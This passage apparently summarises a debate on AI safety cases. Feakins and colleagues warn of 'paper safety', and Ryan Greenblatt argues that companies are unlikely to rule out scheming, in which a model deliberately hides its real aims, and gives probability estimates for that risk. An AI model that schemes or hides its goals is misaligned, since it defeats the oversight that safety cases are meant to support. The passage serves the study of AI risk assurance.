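Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developers have already decided. They point out that in aerospace, a bird-strike test is only one check on an engine that engineers have already designed to be safe. Similarly, an AI developer could change a model's training to limit its ability to help with weapons. A sensitivity analysis at that stage could help the developer choose between designs, but a developer that waits until just before release may have few choices left.

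Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases distort people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that building a good safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies will have time to make high-assurance safety cases. If a company builds AI within about four years that outperforms top human experts, he gives it a less than 20% chance of making such a case. To make one, the company would probably have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its real aims.

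His example of a high standard is a total existential risk of at most 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If unusually favourable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, and scheming would lead to catastrophe, the company would still need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 to meet this standard. If the final argument had seven equally uncertain parts, each would need to be about 99.96% certain.

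Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop development just because they can't make such a case, since they would lose their place at the frontier during a long pause. He also doesn't think the more responsible companies should necessarily stop, because they could use their AI to reduce the risks that others create. He therefore puts more value on research that could produce clear evidence of danger. A low confidence figure could be such evidence if most of the doubt came from specific defeaters that the developers had failed to refute. It would be much less persuasive if it were low mainly because the argument had many parts.
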